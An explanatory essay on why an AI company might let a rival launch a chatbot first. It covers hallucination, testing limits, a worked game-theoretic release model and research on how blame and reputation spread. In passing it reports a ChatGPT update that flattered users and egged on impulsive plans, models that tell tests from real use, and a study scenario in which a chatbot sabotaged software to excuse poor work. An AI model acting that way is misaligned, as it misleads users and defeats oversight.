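# Why an AI company may prefer to let a rival launch first: reputational risk and the costs of being first

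## The decision to release or wait, and the argument for waiting

A company that has built an AI product must decide when to release it. Most of the pressure is to release early, since the first product of its kind may win users whom later products struggle to attract. Yet a company with a working product sometimes lets a competitor go first. One possible reason is to protect its reputation. AI systems make mistakes that their makers did not foresee, some of those mistakes become news, and a company may prefer that the coverage be about a competitor's product.

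The best-known case is Google's in December 2022. OpenAI, a far smaller company, had just released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in conversation. Google had announced a comparable program, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021 but, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022), had let outsiders try it only through three narrow demonstrations. At a company-wide meeting that month, the magazine Entrepreneur reported, an employee asked whether this was a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the technology's reputational risk obliged Google to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

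Dean's answer explains why a large company might be careful, but not why it might be better off if a rival goes first. Explaining that takes a longer argument, which starts with how chatbots fail.

### Why chatbots make mistakes that tests miss

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to produce new text. A chatbot is such a model adapted for conversation. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write sample dialogues and rank the model's answers, then adjusted the model towards the answers they preferred. The resulting chatbot writes fluently, but what it writes may be false.

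*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a body of text. The paper proves that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate on the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Sorting is guesswork for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The second stage is meant to correct such faults, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines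 to answer. False statements are avoidable in principle, since a model can decline to answer, but developers have had a standing reason to train models that guess.

Offensive output is easier to explain, because online text contains a good deal of abuse and a model that imitates this text can reproduce it. Google warned of this when it announced LaMDA, as O'Brien (2023) recalled in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*. Users can also deliberately make a model's output more offensive. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter to learn from the people who talked to it, and within a day it was posting racist messages. Microsoft apologized two days after the launch, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

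Developers test for such faults before release, but they can miss rare ones, partly because tests are small compared with public use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. If a fault appears independently with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 1,000 conversations therefore has about a 1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A million public conversations will produce about ten examples of it, and a screenshot of one is enough for a news story. The public also asks things that testers did not think of. More recently, some models have become able to distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio, Clare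 and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release.

In 2025, public use exposed a fault in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had missed, though better testing might have caught it before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which the company finished rolling out on 25 April. Automated tests had looked good and a small trial group had liked the new version. After two days of public use, it was clear that the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company had not tested specifically for flattery before release, and some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

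Testing is also improving. Jones and colleagues used 900 sample queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model on conversations representative of real use, then checks the predictions against what happens after release. Those conversations come from products that people already use, and a company launching the first product of its kind has few or none of them. The method therefore probably helps least with first launches, where the unknowns are greatest.

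### Release, reputation and the order of arrival

Release means making an AI product available to the public, not just building it, announcing it or showing it to invited testers. The launcher is the company that first makes a given kind of product widely available. A follower is a company that releases a comparable product later, whether it chose to wait or was not ready. For general-purpose chatbots, OpenAI was the launcher and Google was a follower.

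Reputational risk is the chance that a product's failures will reduce the trust that customers, staff, investors or officials have in the company and its other products. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that Google's executives worried a chatbot's mistakes would damage people's trust in existing services such as search.

A first-mover cost is one that falls on a company because it released first, and that a follower avoids or bears only in part. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from releasing first, such as users, data on how people use the product, habit or brand recognition. Reputational risk is a first-mover cost only if a follower would face less of it. Suppose a company would suffer just as much for a bad answer whether it released first or second. It has good reason to improve its product, but no reputational reason to want a rival to launch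 first, unless the rival's experience helps with the improvement.

Four other considerations often travel under the name of reputation, and they give different advice about waiting.

Harm to users and harm to a company's reputation are separate reasons to wait. A chatbot that invents a drug dose can injure someone without making the news, while a rude poem about a politician can get wide coverage and injure nobody. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses an economic model of release timing that separates the damage a failure does to society from the part that the company bears. A rival's release of an equally faulty product might reassure a company that cares about its reputation, but it should not reassure one that cares only about users.

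Legal liability is what a court or regulator can make a company pay or do. It is separate from reputational damage, since a company can lose public trust over an answer that broke no law, or settle a lawsuit without the public hearing of it.

A company may also wait because a new product could reduce sales of an existing one. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* observed that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation. This problem is separate from reputational risk, because a chatbot that never made an error would remove that risk but pose a larger threat to search revenue.

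The hardest distinction to make is between a product held back because of reputational risk and one held back because it is not ready. In principle, an unready product needs more work whatever competitors do, while a product held back for fear of being first can be released once a rival has launched. In practice, companies set their standard of readiness partly by what they think the public will forgive. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, looked back on the decision in 2025, his explanation involved both quality and reputation. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quoted him as saying the chatbot had not reached a level at which people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product".

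### The argument for waiting

With these distinctions in place, the case for letting a rival launch first comes down to five premises:

1. Some failures appear only after public release.
2. The launcher takes most of the blame for them.
3. An incumbent, meaning an established company with a large existing business that a failed AI product could damage, loses more from the same failure than a small company does.
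4. A follower learns from the launcher's failures and looks better by comparison.
5. What a company loses by arriving late is smaller than what it saves.

Commentators made the case for waiting soon after ChatGPT appeared. TheWrap predicted that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have gone to Google, and that its shortcomings would teach the public some scepticism before Google released anything. TheWrap also warned in the same article that Google could lose the market if it waited too long.

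The first premise is safest in its modest form. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it already knew the broad kinds of failure to expect. Its announcement warned of plausible but wrong answers, biased behaviour and occasional compliance with harmful requests, and OpenAI said it hoped to hear about problems it did not yet know of. It would count against the premise if a list of faults drawn up before release turned out to contain nearly everything that later embarrassed the company, because a rival's launch would then have little left to reveal.

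A follower that drew as much criticism as the launcher for the same sort of error, or more because people expected it to have learned, would be evidence against the second premise. Google's chatbot Bard may be an example. Its first demonstration, in February 2023, came more than two months after ChatGPT's release, and Mollman (2023) still reported it as "demoralizing". The case is only suggestive, because Google was hurrying by then. Fortune (2023) reported that some Google staff called the announcement "rushed", and that haste may have caused the damage regardless of who launched first.

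The third premise is ambiguous. An incumbent can lose more money than a start-up because it has more to lose, but a start-up with a single product may lose the whole company from a failure that an incumbent would survive. The argument depends only on the first reading, and an incumbent whose AI product failed in public while customers went on using and trusting its older products exactly as before would be evidence against it. Even if true, the premise does not by itself favour launching second, since a large company is still large when it launches later. In the argument, it explains why Google might wait when OpenAI would not.

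Premise four makes two claims that can conflict. One is that a follower can free-ride, learning from a rival's release without suffering the consequences of its failures, and the other is that the follower will look better by contrast. Choi and colleagues show that free-riding can lead companies to delay, and in their model the follower learns more when the two technologies are more alike. But if two chatbots work on the same principles and one fabricates court cases, customers may well conclude that the other will too. Economists call such an effect on rivals a spillover, and it can be harmful or helpful. Similarity therefore makes the launcher's failures more instructive, but may make the follower's contrast with the launcher less convincing. The premise would be weaker if followers repeated faults that the launcher had already exposed, or if trust in every chatbot fell after one had failed.

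The literature is divided on the fifth premise. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) allowed that a first-mover advantage in AI might be weak or absent, and cited business research in which the advantages of arriving late often outweigh those of arriving early. Seven years later, Choi and colleagues built a first-mover advantage into their model for three reasons. Users supply data that improves the product and attracts more users, a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and people who have fitted an assistant into their work find it hard to switch. If customers took up the first product and stayed with it after an equal or better one arrived, that would be strong evidence of a first-mover advantage.

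The argument for waiting probably depends most on the premise that a company loses little by delaying, because the publicity that exposes the first company to blame also brings it users. Some people in 2022 thought the loss would be close to nothing. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired that July after he called LaMDA sentient, told TheWrap that if ChatGPT ever became a real threat, Google would release LaMDA, "which would smoke ChatGPT".

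### Timeline, 2016 to 2023

- 23 March 2016: Microsoft releases Tay on Twitter; it apologises for the chatbot's posts on 25 March.
- May 2021: Google announces LaMDA without releasing it.
- June 2022: Lemoine's claim that LaMDA is sentient becomes public, a date given by TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*.
- August 2022: Google lets users try LaMDA in structured demonstrations through its AI Test Kitchen app.
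- November 2022: Meta opens a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, which VentureBeat noted for antisemitic output; Meta closes it within days.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: Google's staff ask at a company meeting why LaMDA is not public.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and gives it to selected testers.
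- 7 February 2023: Microsoft unveils a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology.
- 14 March 2023: Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, releases its chatbot Claude.
- 21 March 2023: Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain, through a waiting list.

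## When waiting for a rival pays: a model with numbers

Whether the five premises give a company a reason to wait depends on the size of the effects they describe. The economic model by Choi and colleagues measures the costs of failing and of arriving late on the same scale.

The model has two identical firms, each with an AI product it could launch, and two periods. At the start, each firm chooses whether to launch or hold back. A firm that held back chooses again at the start of the second period. Six quantities determine which choice pays:

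- λ is the chance that a firm's product is unsafe. In the model, an unsafe product is certain to cause a disaster in the first period in which the public uses it.
- *L* is what that failure costs the firm. The unit is the profit that a safe product earns in one period without competition, which the model sets at 1.
- δ is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period profits.
- β is the precision of private testing: the chance that a firm's own tests catch an unsafe product while it holds back. The tests never condemn a safe one.
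- ρ is the correlation between the two firms' risks. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe.
- *k* is the share of the second-period market that a lone launcher keeps after its rival arrives. It is always above one half, and the excess is the first-mover advantage.

By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether a launched product is safe. The firm keeps a safe product on the market and withdraws an unsafe one, so it takes the loss from an unsafe product only once. If both firms launch together, each takes half the profit from a safe product or half the loss from an unsafe one. A firm that waits earns nothing in the first period, but it learns the result of its own test and, if the rival launched, whether the rival's product was safe.

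In the paper, *L* is legal liability, and reading it as reputational loss is an interpretation. The arithmetic works for either, because a firm's choice depends on how much it loses from a failure, whether in court or through lost customers. However, the rule that each firm bears only half of *L* when both launch fits liability better than reputation.

### One firm launches and the other follows

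In this example, two products are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1). The chance that they are unsafe is 23% (λ = 0.23), and a failure costs four times what a safe product earns in a period (*L* = 4). The two periods count equally (δ = 1), private tests catch 80% of unsafe products (β = 0.8), and a company that launches first, alone, keeps 55% of the market when its rival arrives (*k* = 0.55). These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real product.

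With these numbers, an early launch loses money on average in the first period. A lone firm earns 1 with probability 0.77 and loses 4 with probability 0.23, which gives 0.77 − 0.92 = −0.15. Launching early can therefore pay only through what it brings in the second period. The possible outcomes are:

- **Both launch.** Together the firms expect −0.15 in the first period. In the second they expect 0.77, since a safe product earns 1 and they will have withdrawn an unsafe one. The total is 0.62, or 0.31 each.
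- **One launches.** The launcher bears the whole −0.15 and then keeps 55% of the 0.77, which leaves it with 0.2735. The follower enters only if the launcher's product has proved safe, and its 45% is worth 0.3465.
- **Neither launches.** Both firms test privately, and each launches in the second period unless its test finds a fault. Half of a safe market is worth 0.385 to each firm. The risk that an unsafe product passes its test costs each firm 0.1656 on average, which leaves 0.2194.

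| | If the rival launches | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that launches expects | 0.31 | 0.2735 |
| A firm that holds back expects | 0.3465 | 0.2194 |

A firm that expects its rival to launch does better by holding back (0.3465) than by launching (0.31). If it expects the rival to hold back, it does better by launching (0.2735) than by also holding back (0.2194). So when one firm launches and the other follows, neither would gain by changing its choice. Both would prefer to be the follower, but the launcher still goes ahead because it would do worse if neither firm launched.

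The follower gains only by free-riding on what the launch reveals. In the model, a firm whose product failed in the second period, alone on the market, would still lose the full *L*. The follower avoids this loss because it never launches an unsafe product, so waiting can be worthwhile even if the public would blame a follower as harshly as a launcher. The follower also gains nothing from looking better than a disgraced rival, because with ρ at 1, a launcher's failure proves that the follower's product is unsafe too, and the follower stays out.

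The result is sensitive to the first-mover advantage, which depends on how many early users stay. If the launcher keeps 60% of the market instead of 55%, the follower's payoff drops to 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.308, slightly less than the 0.31 it would get by launching alongside its rival. The payoff from launching alone is now 0.312, still well above the 0.2194 each firm gets if both wait. Each firm therefore does better by launching whatever the other does, so both launch at once.

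### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Choi and colleagues find that competition can lead two firms to act earlier or later than would earn them the most in total.

Premature release is most likely when private tests are good. Suppose tests catch every unsafe product (β = 1) and a lone launcher keeps 70% of the market, with the other numbers as before. The firms would learn nothing from launching now that they could not learn from a test, and if both held back they would earn 0.385 each. But a firm that launched alone would earn slightly more, 0.389, and leave its rival with 0.231. Both therefore launch, and each earns 0.31. In the paper, this outcome is called a race to the bottom.

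A weaker first-mover advantage can still produce the same rush if each firm fears being left behind. If a lone launcher keeps 65%, launching alone yields 0.3505, less than the 0.385 each firm gets when both wait, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But a firm that expects its rival to launch will also launch, because waiting would leave it with 0.2695 instead of 0.31.

The opposite distortion, in which both firms wait although both would do better if they launched together, appears when tests are less reliable and the product is riskier. If the chance of an unsafe product in the worked case rises from 23% to 26%, each firm expects 0.22 if both launch and 0.183 if both wait. But a firm whose rival launches can expect 0.333 by waiting to learn from that launch, so neither will launch alongside the other. Neither will launch alone either, because it would expect only 0.107,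 less than the 0.183 it expects if both wait.

These cases show that when the firms are identical, one waits for the other to launch only under narrow conditions. If the other values in the worked case stay the same, both firms launch at once when the chance of an unsafe product is below about 21.6%. Between 21.6% and 24.2%, one launches and the other follows. Above 24.2%, neither launches early, although an early launch would raise their combined profits at risks up to about 28.1%. A company that hopes to follow therefore needs the risk to be high enough to make waiting attractive but low enough that its rival still launches.

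"Too little" early release here means too little to maximize the firms' combined profits, which may not be best for society. Choi and colleagues show that if a failure does enough damage to society and the two periods count equally, society does best when neither firm launches early. For a single firm, the most profitable time to launch is also the best for society when the firm's loss from a failure equals the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is consumers' benefit from a safe product as a multiple of the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns, for example, the firm should bear a third of the harm.

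### When one firm has more to lose

Because Choi and colleagues assume identical firms, their model cannot explain why Google would wait when OpenAI would not. It also leaves out any harm that one firm's failed launch does to a rival that hasn't launched. The calculations in the two extensions below are based on the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

In the first extension, the firms differ in how much they would lose from a failure, *L*, and everything else stays as in the worked case. If its rival launches, a firm expects 0.77 − 0.115*L* from launching too, because it bears half of its *L* with probability 0.23. It expects 0.3465 from waiting, whatever its *L*, so waiting is better once *L* exceeds about 3.7. If its rival holds back, a similar comparison shows that the firm will launch as long as its *L* is below about 4.3.

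Suppose a start-up would lose 2 from a failure and an incumbent would lose 6. The start-up does better by launching than by waiting, whether or not the incumbent launches. The incumbent's expected payoff is 0.3465 if it follows and 0.08 if it launches at the same time, so it waits. The firm with less to lose goes first, as the third premise of the argument for waiting predicts.

Unequal losses also make waiting much less sensitive to the first-mover advantage. When the firms were identical, the follower had no reason to wait once the launcher could keep 60% of the market. The incumbent with an *L* of 6 would keep waiting until that share reached about 90%. It still expects less from waiting than the start-up expects from launching alone, which is about 0.73. But the incumbent is better off if the start-up launches, because it would expect only 0.137 if both firms held back.

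In the model, *L* is the loss relative to the profit from the new product, so a larger company does not always have a larger *L*. A company with a billion existing customers might earn far more from the same chatbot than a start-up could. An incumbent is cautious when the loss is large compared with that profit.

The second extension adds a harmful spillover, in which the follower loses an amount *s* when the launcher fails, even though the follower has released nothing. Assume that a firm whose own product has failed loses nothing more if its rival's fails too. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3465 − 0.23*s*. With *L* at 4 for both firms, this is less than the 0.31 it would get from launching together once *s* exceeds about 0.16.

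That is only 4% of what a lone launcher would lose from its own failure, so even a small spillover removes the gain from waiting when the firms are identical. In the unequal case, the incumbent has an *L* of 6, and launching at once becomes its better choice only if the spillover reaches about 1.16, nearly a fifth of its own potential loss. A helpful spillover, such as customers moving to the company that had been careful, would strengthen the case for waiting.

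### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends most on the assumption that the two products share the same risks. Putting the worked case's other values into the paper's formulas for weaker correlation shows that waiting while a rival launches pays only if ρ is above about 0.84. At that level, if one product fails, there is an 88% chance that the other is unsafe too. With a weaker link, a follower that sees its rival fail may keep a safe product off the market. If it had launched at the start, it would have learned that its product was safe and had the market to itself in the second period.

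Some evidence suggests that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This supports a positive ρ but does not establish one as high as 0.84. The study measured agreement on wrong test answers, whereas a shared chance of public failure also depends on a product's filters, its instructions and how people use it.

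Weak correlation can give a company a different reason to wait. Choi and colleagues find that when failure is more likely than not and the first-mover advantage is small, a firm can hold back in the hope that its rival will fail and leave the market. The follower then profits because the rival is gone, rather than because it has learned anything. This is the closest the model comes to the idea that a follower benefits from comparison with a failed launcher, but it does not happen in the worked case.

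The model also assumes that one period of public use is enough to show whether a product is safe. A rare fault in a real chatbot may stay hidden for longer. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) contrasts two earlier models. In Mariotti's, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals its true quality to everyone, and each firm prefers another to go first. In Kapur's, the first adoption gives only a partial signal, so the remaining firms revise their beliefs and begin another round of waiting. A chatbot launch is probably closer to Kapur's model, because a follower would learn something from its rival's first months but could still release a product with an unnoticed fault.

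The model understates what a follower can learn, because it assumes that a firm that sees its rival fail can only stay out, whereas a real company can fix its product. If the follower in the worked case could always fix its product completely, and the launcher could not return in time to compete, the follower would gain up to 0.23 on top of its 0.3465. Most of that gain would disappear if the launcher could fix its own product just as quickly.

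Being able to withdraw a product matters because it limits the launcher's losses. In the worked case, a firm with no competitor would expect to gain 0.62 by launching at once, but to lose 0.30 if it could not withdraw an unsafe product. Few firms would then go first, so a company that wanted to follow might have nobody to follow. A company can easily close a website, as Meta did with Galactica, but it cannot recall copies of a model that it has published for anyone to download. Damage to a company's reputation can also outlast the product. To account for this, *L* has to include all the later losses that an early failure causes.

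The original model halves *L* when both firms launch, which is doubtful if *L* stands for reputational loss. Two firms that each serve half the market may well split the legal claims, but newspapers do not necessarily give each firm half the coverage. If each firm bore its full loss when both failed, a firm would do better to wait for a launching rival once *L* exceeded about 1.8, instead of 3.7. The model is therefore probably too favourable to launching together, at least where the cost is reputational.

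Price competition also strengthens the case for following. In the paper's base model, two firms share the market without lowering prices, but the paper also considers competition that reduces profits. With a 10% reduction in the worked case, the follower expects 0.312 and a firm that launches alongside its rival expects 0.233. The gap is more than twice as wide as before, because firms that launch together compete in both periods, while a follower competes only in the second.

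### Why other models predict a rush

Economists have modelled both pressures. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses the pressure to go early, called pre-emption, for two firms adopting a new technology. If the first adopter earns more, each firm wants to move just before the date its rival has chosen, and the first adoption moves earlier until leading is worth no more than following. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) analyses the pressure to go late, called strategic delay. In its model, firms with a promising investment can wait to see how many others invest. If everyone waits, nobody learns, so in equilibrium some invest and some hold back. The delay cancels the whole gain from learning, and on average the firms earn no more than if they could not observe each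 other.

The firms in the worked case can fall into a similar trap if neither can predict what the other will do and each leaves its choice to chance. In equilibrium, each launches with a probability of about 60%, so about one time in six neither does. Each firm's expected payoff is then 0.295, less than the 0.31 it would get if both launched. Waiting is a much better plan for a company with good reason to believe its rival will launch, for instance because the rival has little to lose.

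Whether firms race or wait depends partly on how likely the technology is to succeed. In Hoppe's model, the first adoption shows everyone whether an innovation is profitable. The firms race when success is likely, but below a certain chance of success the second firm to adopt earns more than the first, so each waits for the other. A small drop in the chance of success can therefore leave both firms better off, by ending a race that was wasting their profits. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* also finds that the advantage of going second gives firms a reason to wait beyond the ordinary value of keeping their options open, though the waiting firms give up profits when demand is high.

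A more recent paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), models a product that improves steadily as its developer works on it, in a market where the first firm to release takes the larger share. In this model, competition always makes firms release sooner than they otherwise would, and sooner than is best for society. In the preprint's numerical example, where the first firm takes 70% of the market, a firm without competitors would release at time 2.40, and the best release time for society is 2.64. With competition, the release comes at 0.38.

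Qi concludes that both firms release at that early date, but the preprint's formulas point to a different outcome. A firm that expected its rival to release at 0.38 would earn about 0.15 by matching it and about 0.21 by continuing to develop its product until 2.40. It therefore seems more likely that one firm would release early and the other later, much as in Fudenberg and Tirole's analysis. Both releases would still come before the date that is best for society.

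Qi's results differ from those of Choi and colleagues mainly because of learning. In Qi's basic model, a firm loses nothing when its product does harm and learns nothing from a rival's release. Adding a tax that makes firms pay for the harm they cause, but still no learning, moves the release date only from 0.38 to 0.78. The prospect of a loss makes firms more careful, but gives them little reason to want a rival to go first unless they can learn from the rival's experience.

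Qi cites recent releases as evidence of a rush, including four new models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released within two weeks in November 2025. That pattern fits the preprint's prediction, but the case for waiting is strongest for the first product of its kind, and these were new versions of a familiar one. The public had been using chatbots for three years by then, so a company had much less to learn from a rival's release.

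Reluctance to move first can also make firms less cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms deciding when to stop developing a dangerous technology, not when to release it. If each firm learns of its rival's decision only after a delay, each prefers to stop second. While they wait for confirmation, they develop the technology further than they would if they could observe each other perfectly.

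## Who is blamed when an AI product fails in public

Suppose companies A and B have built the same chatbot, which sometimes invents medical studies, but only A has released it. A user posts a screenshot of an invented study, and newspapers criticise A. B's chatbot would have given the same answer, but nobody outside B could have asked it. A gets the blame only because it released its chatbot.

Blame should also depend on A's reputation and on what A told users. If A is a large company that people trust for reliable information, the error should bring it more blame than it would bring a start-up, because people expected better. If A warned users that the chatbot invents facts, some of the blame should move from A to anyone who relied on the answer without checking it. If A promised accurate answers, more of the blame should fall on A.

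People have no reason to connect B with A's error unless they know about B's chatbot. If B has announced it, some may credit B with caution, while others may suspect that its chatbot has the same fault, as it does in this case. Google was in this position when ChatGPT appeared, because it had already announced LaMDA.

If B releases its chatbot six months later without fixing the flaw, it might get less blame than A did because invented studies are no longer news, or more blame because A's experience had warned it. This case matters most to a company that plans to launch second, since staying out of the market protects it only until it releases a product.

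The premise that the launcher takes most of the blame therefore combines two claims. The first is that a company avoids most of the blame while its product is unreleased, and the second is that a follower gets less blame than the launcher did for the same failure. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### Why the launcher is the easiest target

A newspaper can report a product's failure only if it can identify the product. This is easy with a chatbot, because a screenshot of a bad answer usually shows the product's name, and readers can often try the same question themselves. The public sees no screenshots of an unreleased chatbot unless a tester or an employee leaks one.

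Some of these screenshots do more damage than they should. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. So when an AI system failed at something people find easy, they inferred too much about its performance on other tasks. A chatbot that gets a simple sum wrong may still be good at summarising contracts, but many people who see the mistake will doubt that it is. The kind of error also matters. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants named invented information as the fault most likely to make them stop using a chatbot.

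People sometimes blame the model or the user instead of the company. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked participants who was responsible when a chatbot manipulated its user. In a scenario about simulated authority, 22 named the company, eight the model and two the user. In another, about opaque reasoning, 13 named the model and 11 the company. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often blamed the user for not understanding the AI's limits or not walking away, although some blamed the developer. Mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) were reluctant to fault the AI system itself. Depending on the scenario, between 9.5% and 39.6% of their verdicts assigned it any fault.

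*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the situation of a company that launches first. In one version of the story, a developer's security tests show that its AI system can attack banks, and the developer releases it anyway to outpace competitors. A user then orders the system to hack bank accounts. The 81 people who read this version rated the user's blame at about 88 out of 100, the developer's at 78 and the AI system's at 49. In the other version, the developer skips the tests, and the user asks only for money and lets the system choose the method. Readers judged the developer about as harshly in both versions.

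A company that rushes out a faulty product can therefore expect a good deal of blame, even when a user deliberately causes the harm. But the story used in the experiment has only one developer, so the results cannot show how people would divide blame between a company that launched a system and a rival that was holding back the same one.

One finding suggests that companies have some protection when an AI product they launch fails. Earlier research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, as summarised by Longoni, Cian and Kyung in the paper on AI failures discussed below, found that people think less badly of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did, because they hold the algorithm less responsible.

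### What a well-known company puts at risk

The thought experiment assumed that an error would hurt a trusted company more. Research on ordinary products gives one reason to expect this, which is that a failure can also harm a company's other products. In *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall*, Mackalski and Belisle found that a 2003 recall of Land O'Lakes butter hurt other products in the same brand family, as well as shops' own-label products, though the harm soon faded. If a company puts its name on a chatbot, the chatbot's mistakes may likewise hurt the company's search engine or office software, whereas a start-up with one product has no others at risk.

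*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), however, found that larger companies lost much less of their expected share value after a chemical accident than smaller ones did. The paper examined 92 accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000. On average, the company responsible lost about 1% of its expected share value in the five days after an accident. The paper suggests that large companies are better at public relations and have other businesses to cushion the loss.

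The two findings are compatible because a large company can lose a smaller fraction of its value and still lose more money. A 0.2% fall costs a trillion-dollar company $2 billion. The loss matters relative to the new product's profit, so an incumbent that expects little profit from a chatbot can be right to worry about a failure that investors would barely notice.

### How one company's failure can hurt its rivals

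Letting a rival go first is less safe if the rival's failure makes customers distrust the whole category. In three experiments, Roehm and Tybout (2006, *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*) found that a scandal at one brand is more likely to change what people believe about its product category and competitors when the brand is typical of the category, or when the fault concerns something typical of the category. Bad news about Burger King's hamburger meat, for example, can lower people's opinion of Wendy's.

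This complicates the argument for waiting. The first product of its kind will almost certainly seem typical, because people know no others. Inventing facts is also a typical fault of chatbots. For both reasons, damage from the first company's failure should spread to its rivals more easily than damage from the failure of a company entering a crowded market.

Car recalls can also harm rival brands. For *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (2016), Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis followed online comments about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model led to more complaints about others, both within the same brand and among competing brands' models of the same type. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and stronger from a dominant brand to a weaker one than the reverse. Online comments made the recalls' damage to sales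 about 4.5 times as large. According to the AMA's digest of the study, *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017), a 1% rise in concerns about a rival model cost $3.8 million in monthly sales.

Rivals can also gain. Borah and Tellis found that complaints after a recall raised the sales of the nearest rival from another country, and in the butter case, the harm did not reach competing brands. One participant in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* said of a badly behaved chatbot, "I would have actually gone to another model". Whether a failure helps or hurts a rival seems to depend on whether customers see the rival as an alternative or expect the same problems from it.

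There are signs that people tend to generalize more from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms than from one person's mistake to other people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In a typical experiment, participants read a news article about a mistake that either an algorithm or a person had made while allocating disability benefits in Arkansas. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 for algorithms and 4.84 for people. Technology workers showed a similar gap in an experiment about detecting fraud. Participants also thought that algorithms resembled one another more than people did, and this belief accounted statistically for most of the effect.

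In one of the experiments, participants read about a mistake in calculating unemployment benefits made by an algorithm, a person or a brand. They rated the chance of another failure at 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand. Those who read about a brand mostly attributed the mistake to people. A chatbot is both an algorithm and a brand, so how far people generalise from its failure may depend on whether they remember it as a mistake by "AI" or by a particular company. Longoni and colleagues did not test a branded algorithm. Because every participant read about some failure, the results show that people generalise more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's, but not how much trust in the second algorithm fell.

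In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), some of the 720 participants read about a chatbot assistant at work that installed harmful software to give itself an excuse for falling behind. A control group read about a chatbot that followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely that chatbot and chatbots in general were to act immorally. The misconduct raised the rating of the offending chatbot by 1.90 points and that of chatbots in general by 1.19, almost two-thirds as much.

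In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal. Its misconduct still worsened opinions of AI in general, whereas the same misconduct by a human named Ezal did not affect opinions of humans in general. Giving an AI product its own name may therefore do little to stop its failures from harming the reputation of AI in general. But the experiment did not measure opinions of competing companies, and plotting to avoid work is a more unusual failure for a chatbot than inventing a fact. People may also think less of chatbots but keep using the one they prefer.

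### The reputation an industry shares

King, Lenox and Barnett used the term "reputation commons" for the reputation that companies in an industry share. A commons is a resource that many people use and no one controls, such as a fishing ground. If outsiders cannot easily tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company lowers their opinion of the whole industry.

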